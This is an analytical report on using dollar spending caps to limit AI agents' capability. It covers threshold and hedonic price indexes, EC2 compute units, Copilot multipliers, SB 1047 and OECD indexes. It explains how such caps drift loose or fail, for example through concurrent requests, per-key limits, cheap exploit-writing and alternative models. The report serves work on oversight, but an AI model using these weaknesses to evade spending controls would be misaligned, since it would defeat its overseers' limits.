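A threshold index avoids most of these problems because it tracks the price of whichever model reaches a set score most cheaply. No one has to choose a successor when a model is retired, and the index falls as soon as a cheaper model reaches the score. Roodman has already built a very similar index for five benchmarks.

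In Roodman and Bye's o3 example, 3 dollars paid for o3 to answer ten GPQA Diamond questions at 75 percent accuracy in January 2025. By the middle of 2026, a 3-dollar cap indexed to the price of that score would have fallen to about 0.4 cents. That amount paid for about ten answers from GPT-5.6 Luna at the same accuracy, so the indexed cap would have allowed about the same amount of work on GPQA Diamond questions.

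For other work, the result depends on how well the benchmark represents that work. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a 3-dollar cap would fall after one year to 56 cents if the operator used GPQA Diamond and to 26 cents with the mock AIME papers. With SWE-bench Verified, which is the closest of the three to an agent's usual work, it would fall to 64 cents, but this estimate is the least certain, with a confidence interval from 9 cents to 4.41 dollars.

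A cheap model trained on leaked questions can reach a score without having the ability it is meant to measure, so the index falls too far and the cap becomes too strict. This inconveniences customers with honest work to do, but it is the safer mistake if the cap is meant to limit capability. The more dangerous mistake is to miss a cheap model that is good at the work, perhaps because nobody has tested it or because someone has found a better way to prompt it. Leaked questions aside, a threshold index built from published results can only match or exceed c(q, t), which covers every model and method, so its errors tend to leave the cap too loose.

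Benchmarks also get retired. For example, an index based on Vals AI's results on SWE-bench Verified would have stopped falling when Vals AI stopped running the benchmark, and a cap tied to that index would have become a fixed dollar cap.

Temporary prices need their own rule. Gundlach and colleagues discard models listed at zero dollars, which they believe are mostly promotional offers. If a threshold index included such an offer, the cap would fall to zero. If it included a brief price cut, like GLM 5.3 Flash's in October 2026, the cap would tighten and then loosen again. An operator could allow the index only to fall. That is sensible for open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it, but a brief sale at a loss would keep the cap low long after the sale ended.

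### Why an index can hold only one level in place

Even a perfectly measured threshold index keeps a cap steady at one level of capability on one kind of task. Holding capability at level Q requires B(t) to equal c(Q, t) on every date, and putting this into the indexing rule gives

I(t) / I(0) = c(Q, t) / c(Q, 0)

The index therefore has to fall in exact proportion to the cost of Q. Suppose instead that it follows some other level, R, and that the cost of Q falls by a factor of g_Q a year while the cost of R falls by a factor of g_R. After t years, the cap exceeds the cost of Q by a factor of

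(g_Q / g_R)^t

This factor can be large. In Gundlach and colleagues' score bands on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. If a 3-dollar cap that just holds an agent at a level in the top band is tied to the price of a level in the bottom band, after a year the cap will have fallen to 1.76 dollars, but the level it was meant to hold will cost under 10 cents, making the cap about 18 times too loose. Tying a cap on a low level to the price of a high one would make it about 18 times too strict.

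A single index could keep a cap buying the same amount of work at every level only if all levels got cheaper at the same rate. In symbols, c(q, t) would have to split into a part that depends only on the level and a part that depends only on the date. The score bands are strong evidence that c(q, t) doesn't split this way. The same problem arises between subjects. If an operator indexes a cap perfectly to a GPQA Diamond score, the cap still buys about 2.2 times as much mock AIME work of a given standard after a year, because the price of that work fell by a factor of 11.7 while the price of the GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 5.3.

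A cap that is 18 times too loose in dollars can have only a moderate effect on an agent's performance. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate for GPQA Diamond, 0.57 logits for every tenfold increase in spending, eighteenfold spending would add about 0.72 logits, enough to raise a score from 70 percent to 83. This conversion is rough because it assumes the relationship between cost and score holds steady. On AIME, where extra spending raises scores more, the same error would raise a score from 70 percent to 94.

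The gap probably wouldn't keep growing 18-fold every year, either. The cost of a level falls fastest when the level is new, so the decline in the top band should slow as it ages. For the same reason, an operator can't replace the index with a fixed schedule, such as dividing the cap by 31 every January. Someone has to measure the cost of the chosen level often. If that cost falls 31-fold a year, a cap that the operator updates every three months is 2.4 times as high as it should be by the end of each quarter.

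An operator who can measure c(Q, t) that well hardly needs an index, because the measured cost is the right cap. Indexing saves effort only when a published price tracks the cost of Q, and so far none has done so reliably.

### Abilities with no past price, and caps too small to use

The rule needs a starting price, I(0), but an ability that no model had on the starting date has no such price. This is a problem because people who want to limit capability often worry most about abilities that don't exist yet. In February 2026, an operator who wanted to keep agents below 93 percent on SWE-bench Verified could not have set a starting price for that level, because no model on the benchmark's leaderboard had come close to it. By September, Luna reached it for 4 cents a problem, a small fraction of a 3-dollar cap.

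A threshold-indexed cap can also shrink until useless. At Roodman's average rate of 13-fold a year, 3 dollars becomes 23 cents after one year and 1.8 cents after two. Late in a long run, one step with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 4 cents, half for rereading 100,000 cached tokens and half for writing 500 new ones. The cap would fall below the price of that step after about 20 months. After about 27 months, it would fall below one cent, the smallest amount Anthropic's session budgets can express.

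From then on, the cap would be a limit of one request, since the platform finishes any request it starts. If Fable 5.2 wrote 50,000 tokens in that request, the output would cost 2 dollars, more than a hundred times a cap of 1.8 cents. Meanwhile, an agent doing harmless work in small steps would have to use the cheapest models for everything.

### Amazon's compute unit

Amazon defined a fixed unit of computing power long before anyone charged for AI by the token. Its cloud service, EC2, rents out virtual servers by the hour. It began with a single size and added two larger ones on 22 October 2007, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2* (2007). Jinesh explained at the time, in *Amazon EC2 Gets More Muscle*, that Amazon introduced the EC2 Compute Unit to help customers compare the sizes. One unit equaled the power of a 1.0 to 1.2 GHz Opteron or Xeon processor from 2007.

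Amazon gave each core more units when it introduced faster chips. Barr, in *New EC2 High-Memory Instances*, announced a server with eight virtual cores at 3.25 units each, or 26 units, for $2.40 an hour. A Large server from 2007 had four times the power of the original one-unit server, so 26 units equaled one of the new servers or six and a half of the 2007 Large servers. A limit of 26 units would have allowed roughly the same amount of computing even as the hardware improved, which is what an indexed dollar cap is supposed to do.

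The unit kept that meaning only for the kind of work that Amazon measured. Broadcom's *Compute Units in the EC2 Instance Hours report* quotes Amazon's definition of the unit as a relative measure of "integer processing power," or speed at whole-number calculations. Amazon also reserved the right to add or replace the tests used to define it. The blog Yellow Bricks (2010) quoted a customer who had run a MySQL database on servers that Amazon sold as equivalent. The database ran significantly worse on servers with older Opteron chips than on those with newer Xeons, which had a faster clock and six times as much cache memory. A dollar cap indexed to GPQA has the same problem, because equal indexed dollars do not buy equal amounts of mathematics.

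Amazon quietly dropped the unit in 2014 and began listing processor types and clock speeds, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS. InformationWeek's *Amazon's 'Virtual CPU'?* complained about the change because the old units "at least had a definition attached to them." AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2* later explained that the company began sharing processor details because customers wanted to use specialized features. A single number had been useful for comparing three similar servers, but it was less useful once there were hundreds of kinds.

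Amazon still limits how much its customers can rent, but it no longer adjusts for faster chips. The *Amazon EC2 FAQs* list a default limit of 128 virtual processors for the P series, the servers meant for training and running large AI models. Processors count the same toward that limit "regardless of generation," so a customer who switches to newer servers can do more under it. Amazon also raises the limit automatically as a customer's use grows.

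A revived compute unit would fix only a small part of the problem for AI, because a cap in units of computing power would adjust for better chips but not for better algorithms. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate for algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given GPQA Diamond score would still fall about threefold every year.

### Copilot's request multipliers

A more recent example is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which measured use against a model instead of a chip. From June 2025, GitHub counted its customers' use in premium requests. Each prompt counted as one request times a multiplier that depended on the model. GitHub's documentation from the spring of 2026 lists multipliers of 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 for Opus 4.1. The $10 monthly plan included 300 requests, so it covered 300 prompts to Sonnet 4.5, 100 to Opus 4.5 or 30 to Opus 4.1.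 Extra requests cost 4 cents each.

GitHub's multipliers were relative prices with a mid-range model as the standard, and they had the same problem as an index of one model's list price. Opus 4.5 was newer and more capable than Opus 4.1, but its multiplier was less than a third as large, so a subscriber who switched to it got more prompts from the same allowance. Three older or smaller models had a multiplier of zero, so the allowance didn't limit their use.

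An even bigger problem was that the multiplier depended on the model but not on the amount of work. GitHub counted only the prompts a user sent, not the steps the agent then took by itself. A prompt to Opus 4.6 used three requests, worth 12 cents, whether the agent answered in one step or worked all afternoon. That was tolerable while most people asked short questions. By 2026, a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) conceded this when it announced a new system, and said it had been absorbing much of the difference.

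On 1 June 2026, GitHub moved its monthly subscribers to credits. It now charges for input, output and cached tokens at each model's listed rate, and the 10-dollar plan includes 10 dollars of credits. Subscribers with annual plans could keep the old system until their plans ran out, but with new multipliers, which GitHub published in a table. A few of them show how far the old ones had drifted:

| Model | Old multiplier | New multiplier | Prompts from 300 requests, before and after |
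|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 27 | 100 → 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 300 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.33 | 6 | 909 → 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 300 → 300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 1 | Unlimited → 300 |

The corrections range from no change to a factor of 18, so no single index could have produced them. They also moved in the opposite direction from token prices. Copilot's old allowance had loosened because agents did more work per prompt, and an index of token prices would not have reflected that.

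The credits fix the counting, since a long session now costs more than a short one. But they are dollars at list price, like Anthropic's session budgets, so they loosen in the same way. GitHub replaced multipliers that it had to keep correcting by hand with a unit whose value changes with market prices. The multipliers remain only on the remaining annual plans, where they are much easier to maintain because GitHub does not give those subscribers any new models.

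### The 100-million-dollar test in SB 1047

California came close to writing a sum of this kind into law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety protocols, prepare for a full shutdown and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The bill used dollars to decide whom to regulate, not to cap spending, but a dollar threshold drifts as prices change in the same way a cap does.

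An early version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, along with some others, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Orrick (2024), another law firm, reported that the bill had added a cost test by July. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than 100 million dollars at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. From 2026, the state would have adjusted the dollar amount every year for California consumer price inflation.

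Under the market-price clause, a developer that owned its chips, or rented them at a private discount, would still have had to value the computing at what others paid for it. The developer would have made that assessment itself, though the bill required it to be reasonable.

Neither clause deals with falling prices. The two tests coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar, and below that price the cost test is harder to meet. If the price started there and fell 30 percent a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for hardware, 100 million dollars would buy about 6 × 10^26 operations after five years. With inflation at 3 percent, the adjusted threshold of 116 million dollars would buy nearly 7 × 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would be covered at the start and exempt after five years. The inflation clause makes this drift slightly worse, as it does in the 3-dollar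 example. The rise in GPU rents in 2026 would have temporarily counteracted it.

The number of operations used in training has also become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The bill's definition of a newly trained model would have excluded them regardless of cost. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries about the implications for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

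From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations to catch models that reach the frontier with less computing. But the agency would have had no power to lower the threshold of 100 million dollars. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training a model with 10^25 operations costs 10 million dollars, so that model would have stayed exempt even if the agency had cut the computing threshold to a tenth.

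## Do existing price indexes measure capability well enough?

An operator who doesn't want to measure the cost of reaching one benchmark score could tie a cap to a price index for the whole AI market. Statistical agencies have built price indexes for decades, and economists have begun to build them for AI, but the results so far differ too much to be used for setting a cap. Using the same list prices over the same 18 months, one standard method would have cut a $10 cap to $9.00 and another would have cut it to $4.65.

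### Following the same models from month to month

A matched-model index compares each model's price with the price of the same model a month earlier, averages the changes, and chains the monthly averages into a series. Suppose model A costs 10 dollars per million tokens and model B costs 2. A month later, A still costs 10, B has dropped to 1.80, and a new model C, as capable as A, goes on sale at 2 dollars. The ratio of new price to old is 1.00 for A and 0.90 for B. The geometric mean of the two is about 0.95, so the index falls about 5 percent.

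C has no earlier price, so the index leaves it out in its first month. The index includes C from the next month, but if C's price stays at 2 dollars, it contributes no change. Buyers can now get A's capability for a fifth of what it used to cost, but the index never reflects that drop.

The method is popular because it needs no measure of quality. Zhu points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it for software in the consumer price index. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find in *Is Software Eating the World?* that no official price index captures the fall in AI prices.

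Economists have long known about the problem with new products, which can bias an index in either direction. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, studied clothes that Amazon sold from 2013 to 2017. A matched index fell 3.1 percent a year, while a quality-adjusted index fell only 1.0 percent. They suspect that small errors built up in the matched index because it chained so many short comparisons together. Computer chips are a closer parallel to AI. Zhu notes that once chipmakers stopped cutting the posted prices of chips already on sale, a matched index understated how fast computing power was getting cheaper.

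### Putting a price on quality

A hedonic index adjusts for quality with a regression:

log p = α + βθ + δ(t) + error

Here p is a model's price per token and θ measures its capability. The constant α sets the general level of prices. The coefficient β, or price gradient, measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. If β is 0.56, a model one unit more capable costs e^0.56, or about 1.75, times as much. The month effect δ(t) has a separate value for each month and captures price changes that capability doesn't explain. If δ(t) falls by 0.51 over a year, a model of the same capability costs e^(−0.51), or about 60 percent, of what it did. The error covers everything else, such as a premium for a well-known brand.

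In the earlier example, model C would pull δ(t) down in the month it went on sale, because it costs far less than the regression predicts for a model as capable as A. More generally, the index moves between two months by

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

It can therefore fall even if no seller cuts a price, as long as better models arrive at the old prices.

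The price of extra capability also changes over time, so Zhu fits the regression to 13 months at a time, keeps only the final month's movement, and shifts the window forward by a month. A model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much in the first window and about 1.6 times as much in the last.

Within each window, though, the regression has a single δ(t) for each month, so it assumes that all levels of capability get cheaper at the same rate. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the rate differs between score bands.

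### Building a capability scale

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Most of the prices came from archived web pages, whose underlying data often included prices not shown in any visible table. Each price is a weighted average of three parts input price to one part output price. The average leaves out the discount for cached input, so Anthropic's September cut in the cached rate would not have moved the index.

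No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each of 782 models:

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose θ equals d should score 50 percent. A model whose θ is one unit above d should score 73 percent if a is 1 and 88 percent if a is 2.

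Models from 2023 and 2026 have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks. To put them on one scale, Zhu relied on ten anchor benchmarks, which had scores from both older and newer models and still distinguished the newer ones from one another. Zhu fitted the scale to these anchors first and then fitted the other 54 benchmarks around them, so a flaw in an anchor affects the whole scale.

### Seven percent a year or forty

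From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7 percent. The main hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. On these figures, the matched-model index missed 86 percent of the log decline.

The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs over those 18 months. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which was worth 0.58 a year according to the regression. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the fall of 0.51. The entire decline therefore depends on estimates of how much capability improved and what the improvement was worth.

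Zhu handled the uncertainty in the capability estimates in three ways. The main method, chosen before the analysis, draws 20 plausible values of θ for each model and runs the index on each set. The draws ignore prices, which weakens the apparent link between capability and price, so this method's result of 0.51 is probably too low. Treating the best estimate of θ as exact gives 0.89. The third method pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for models that first appeared in the same month, and gives 0.75. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data.

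The indexes also weight every listing equally, however many people use it. Zhu could test the effect of equal weighting on only 56 models, using one marketplace's 2025 records. Quality-adjusted prices for that group fell about sevenfold in a year with equal weighting and about 21-fold with more weight on heavily used models. The matched-model index for the same group rose.

### Why the index falls in steps

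Half of the index's decline came in two months, with falls of 0.15 in February 2025 and 0.23 in September 2025. The next largest fall was 0.10 in May. In each of these months, models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002. The rest came from new arrivals, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 in May, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 in September. Without GPT-5 nano, September's fall would have been 43 percent smaller.

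A cap tied to this index would have dropped by about a fifth in September 2025 and hardly changed in most other months. It would also have adjusted late, because a model can enter the data a month after its launch.

From January to July 2026, the index rose slightly, by 0.05. The immediate reason is that models released in those months cost, on average, about what the regression predicted for their capability. The interval for the estimate runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so prices may have kept falling slowly. The period also ended just as the big price cuts of 2026 began.

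A $10 cap tied to the index from January 2025 would have fallen to about $4.45 by that December, then risen to about $4.65 by the following July.

Zhu's first version ran through August 2026 and reported a faster decline, of 0.73 a year. For August, Zhu had taken prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, which brought in a largely different set of listings. The index fell by about a third that month, but the median price change among the 203 models priced in both July and August was zero. A cap tied to the index would have fallen by about a third because of a change in the data source. Zhu noticed the problem only after seeing the August result, and then excluded August despite a rule set beforehand that would have kept it in.

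### The price of a finished task

In the first version, Zhu also concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, the finding mentioned earlier in connection with reasoning models. Zhu withdrew that conclusion in the November 2026 revision because the data can't establish it.

Zhu estimated the price of a task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu applied the same counts to every earlier month. Two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an older price with a newer token count.

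The results don't even agree on the direction of the change:

| Version of the index | Period | Annual log change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The intervals are so wide that the price of a task could have halved in a year or doubled.

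Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold fall in price each year is a log decline of 2.56 a year, five times Zhu's main rate per token. Zhu explains that the per-task data can't test Roodman's estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data between April 2025 and July 2026. Roodman's method also allows a choice among a model's reasoning settings and token budgets, which a fixed token count rules out.

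The two studies differ even when Zhu looks only at the cheapest models. The lowest token price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by a factor of 2.3 among those above the 75th percentile. Different periods and thresholds probably explain part of the gap between these factors and 13. Another part may come from models needing fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example. An index of token prices can't measure that saving, however well it adjusts for quality.

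### Six suspect benchmarks

Zhu also checked whether the capability scale was reliable enough to support a price index. Zhu looked for signs of leaked test questions by identifying anchors on which models from different years scored differently despite having the same estimated capability. Six of the nine anchors this test could cover showed the pattern: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, the AI2 science questions and GPQA Diamond.

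Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. A more direct test would compare models released before and after each benchmark came out. That test was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, because they are older than nearly all the models in the data. GPQA Diamond is on the list, which is a problem for the rest of the evidence on prices because many of the threshold studies rely on it.

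When Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors, the ranking of models hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998. The measured fall in prices changed a great deal:

| How Zhu handled uncertainty in θ | Annual log decline, all ten anchors | Annual log decline, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
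| Pulled toward the monthly average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimate treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The drop is clear in the second and third rows, but the uncertainty in the first row is too great to establish that the rate changed.

The same ranking of models can go with different price falls. Suppose model A has a capability of 0 and costs 1 dollar, and model B has a capability of 1 and costs 4 dollars, so each extra unit of capability multiplies the price by four. A better model, C, is then released at 4 dollars. If C's capability is 2, it would have cost 16 dollars under the old pattern, so the price of capability has fallen to a quarter of its old level. If C's capability is 1.5, it would have cost 8 dollars, so the price has fallen to half. C ranks first in both cases, but a 10-dollar cap would drop to 2.50 dollars in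 the first and 5 dollars in the second.

In Zhu's data, removing the six anchors mainly changed the price gradient, which is the estimated value of each unit of capability. With the best estimates of θ treated as exact, the typical gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.48, while the average gain in capability rose only from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations.

### Why a cap needs the distances between models

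A ranking is enough to choose the best model or to forbid every model ranked above a certain one. To adjust a dollar cap, the operator also has to know how many dollars offset a given improvement in capability.

The regression makes this precise. At a fixed token price, log p doesn't change, so any fall in δ(t) has to be matched by a rise in θ:

dθ/dt = −(dδ/dt) / β

This is the earlier equation for how fast a cap loosens, applied to token prices. With Zhu's main method, dividing a decline of 0.51 a year by a typical gradient of 0.56 gives a rise of about 0.9 standard deviations a year in the capability available at a given token price. The other five estimates give between 0.8 and 0.9. All six are therefore fairly close on how much better a model the same token price buys. They differ on how far the price should fall to offset that improvement, which matters because a cap has to be set in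 dollars.

Other methods depend even more heavily on the spacing. Bontadini and colleagues define the quality-adjusted price of AI as its observed price divided by an index of capability. Using that formula requires knowing that one model is, say, twice as capable as another, which is a stronger claim than that it is a certain distance ahead.

Zhu's other checks gave mixed results. The scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's capability index across 504 models, and newer models generally rank higher, but almost any sensible scale would pass both tests. In a stricter check, rankings based on answers to individual questions from five benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.73 with the scale, but the correlation on chess puzzles was only 0.10. Zhu also couldn't establish whether capability is one thing or several. If it is several, a cap on coding agents could follow a price index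 that had fallen mostly because models got better at science exams.

The scale is most precise for the strongest models, because laboratories and leaderboards test them on more benchmarks. That helps an operator who is worried about frontier models. Older and weaker models, including many of the cheapest, are harder to place on it.

These scales are still changing. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical model with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. An operator whose cap depended on such a scale would have to decide whether to recalculate the cap after each revision.

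### The OECD's index

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OECD's own quality-adjusted price index fell 80 percent in two years. Zhu dates the fall to between March 2023 and January 2025 and converts it to a decline of 0.88 a year in logs, near the top of Zhu's own range. The OECD's figure covers an earlier period than Zhu's and includes models that handle images and audio, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

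The 2026 update in OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* covers only language models. Its price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51 percent a year (0.72 in logs). The OECD warns that cheaper tokens may not make AI cheaper to use, because agents need many more tokens for each task.

André and colleagues also track which models offer the best performance for their price. On average, cheaper and better models replaced 30 percent of them each month. At that rate, a model remains among the best for a little over three months, so an operator who chose one as the reference model for a cap would soon need another.

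For language models, OECD's *AIKoD data* describes a quality score that averages several benchmarks and human preference ratings. The benchmarks include MMLU and GPQA, so the index may share some of the problems Zhu found. The index also averages each model's price across all the companies that offer it, but a user with a dollar cap can choose the cheapest one.

The OECD also adjusts for hidden reasoning tokens, which users pay for but don't see, but its description of the adjustment looks wrong. As described, the adjustment multiplies a model's output price by the share of output tokens that are visible. If a model writes 9,000 hidden tokens for every 1,000 visible ones, that would turn a price of $10 per million output tokens into $1, when a million visible tokens would really cost $100. The OECD may have inverted the fraction only in its description, but if the index uses the formula as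 written, it makes reasoning models look far too cheap.

### One 10-dollar cap under seven rates

If the log of a price index falls by r a year, a 10-dollar cap tied to the index falls to 10 × e^(−1.5r) dollars after 18 months. The table shows the result for the rates above and for two rates from the threshold studies.

| Source of the rate | Period of the data | What it prices | Fall per year | 10-dollar cap after 18 months |
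|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens | 7% | $9.00 |
| Zhu, slowest hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens | 29% | $6.00 |
| Zhu, main hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens | 40% | $4.65 |
| OECD, language models | January 2024 to April 2026 | Tokens | 51% | $3.42 |
| Zhu, fastest hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens | 59% | $2.63 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fivefold | April 2024 to November 2025 | Benchmark runs | 80% | $0.89 |
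| Roodman, 13-fold | Since 2023 | Benchmark scores | 92% | $0.21 |

These rates come from different periods and measure different things, so the table shows how sensitive a cap is to the choice of index, but not which rate is right. The highest cap is 42 times the lowest. Even the hedonic estimates, which use the same prices and period, differ by more than a factor of two.

The slower rates may be correct for the indexes' intended purpose. A statistical agency measuring how much AI the economy produced needs an average over everything on sale, and Zhu and the OECD built their indexes for uses like that. A cap on capability, however, has to follow the cost of a single level of capability. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, an operator who used the matched-model index would have a 9-dollar cap on work that now cost 21 cents.

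## What can a dollar cap still do, and how should one be set?

Dollars are a better unit than tokens or hours for controlling a bill. An operator who wants to limit capability can still write the cap in dollars, but also has to control which models are used and at what prices.

### What dollars do well

A dollar cap can cover an agent's text generation, web searches and server time together, although they have no natural unit in common. Anthropic's session budgets, for example, add up such usage at list prices. Measuring in dollars also makes the usage of different models comparable. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents on general tasks, an average run took 237,000 tokens with DeepSeek V3.2 and 114,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, but the DeepSeek run cost 7 cents and the Opus run cost 63 cents. A limit of 150,000 tokens would have cut off the average DeepSeek run but let the average Opus run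 finish at nine times the price.

But the total includes only what someone has priced. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents try to make a language model run faster, a full evaluation of one agent used about $48 of GPU time, which a cap on inference alone would not count.

Operators can also compare what an agent spends with what people would be paid for the same work. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to give better value than agents on the same problem. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1 percent speedup, or about 2,500 dollars at 150 dollars an hour, according to The Decoder. METR then let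 six AI models spend up to 10,000 dollars each, and they made only small contributions. At the human rate, 10,000 dollars would have paid for a speedup of about 4 percent.

This comparison helps an operator decide whether a job is worth the money, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do. A cap tied to wages loosens about as fast as a flat cap, as does one tied to consumer prices. A wage-based cap also starts out very high on large jobs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes the creator of Bun, a programming tool with 535,496 lines of code, who thought a rewrite in another language would take a small team a year. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each at METR's rate would cost 900,000 dollars. A cap at 3 percent of that would be 27,000 dollars, which may be good value for the company but would restrain very few agents.

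Dollar caps are most useful against runaway tasks. Moberg (2026), in *Guardrails*, recommends OpenRouter's spending limits as protection against a single runaway script. Falling prices don't weaken this use of a cap.

Even this protection depends on how spending is counted. As with Anthropic's session budgets, simultaneous requests can push spending past a limit set through Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If 200 helpers each send a 50-cent request at the same time when 1 dollar remains, spending exceeds the limit by 99 dollars. OpenRouter applies its limits to each user and each key separately, so three people under a 50-dollar daily limit can spend a total of 150 dollars a day. By default, its limits also don't count spending that a customer routes through their own account with a provider.

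### Cheap but dangerous tasks

A dangerous task may cost so little that no practical cap would exclude it. Researchers who used language models to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, spent about 24 dollars for each one that worked. Plenty of legitimate work costs more. In *Beyond Final Scores*, a mid-2026 evaluation of models on long AI research tasks, the average cost of a task ranged from 3.90 dollars for LongCat-2.0 to 89.90 dollars for Claude Opus 4.7.

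An operator could set the cap at 3 dollars and accept the lost work. But if prices halve every three to five months, a 24-dollar task fits under a 3-dollar cap after 9 to 15 months. Someone who intends harm and pays for their own agent can set a higher cap.

A cap may also exclude one model while allowing another that is almost as capable. In the same evaluation, Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772, counting each model's best of three attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged $16.50 a task, so a $20 cap would rule out the typical Opus run but leave most of the ability available through GPT-5.5.

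Costs still matter for long, hard tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. In software and cybersecurity, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

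AISI's results also show how much a tight budget can limit the best models. On short cybersecurity tasks, it estimated that leading models with 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices and the token mix of the earlier 50-step run, those budgets would cost about 4 dollars and 87 dollars. A 4-dollar cap at those prices would therefore prevent the models from completing many of the longer tasks.

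Finishing a job can cost disproportionately more than starting it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long office-style computer tasks, found that the number of tokens needed rises steeply as agents approach full completion. A dollar cap could therefore let an agent do much of such a job but stop it before it finishes.

How much protection a dollar cap gives depends on which models can do the work. At the same token mix, a billion tokens cost about 1,750 dollars with Astra but about 12 dollars with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepInfra, the cheapest of the three hosts compared earlier. If the cheaper model can't do a week-long task, a 20-dollar cap may hold for a while, but it no longer helps once a model at that price can. The price of a short dangerous task was never much of an obstacle, so an operator has to restrict the agent's tools and permissions or use a model that can't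 or won't do the task.

### How a dollar cap becomes a token cap

An operator can stop price changes from moving a cap by allowing only one model and always using its prices from a particular day. Suppose the model costs a dollars per token of new input, c per token of cached input and b per token of output. If a task uses N, C and W tokens of each kind, the cap allows new requests while

aN + cC + bW < B

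Dividing by b gives

(a/b)N + (c/b)C + W < B/b

Since a, b, c and B are now constants, this limits a weighted count of tokens. Each output token counts as one, and each input token as a fraction of one. If the seller halves its prices, the agent still gets the same number of tokens and the operator pays half as much.

*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) compares teams of agents at fixed prices. It prices every run at DeepSeek V4 Pro's peak rates from 23 September 2026, which were 1.32 dollars per million input tokens and 3.96 dollars per million output tokens, with no discount for cached input. At these rates, a 5-dollar cap would allow about 1.26 million output tokens, 3.79 million input tokens, or a mix of the two.

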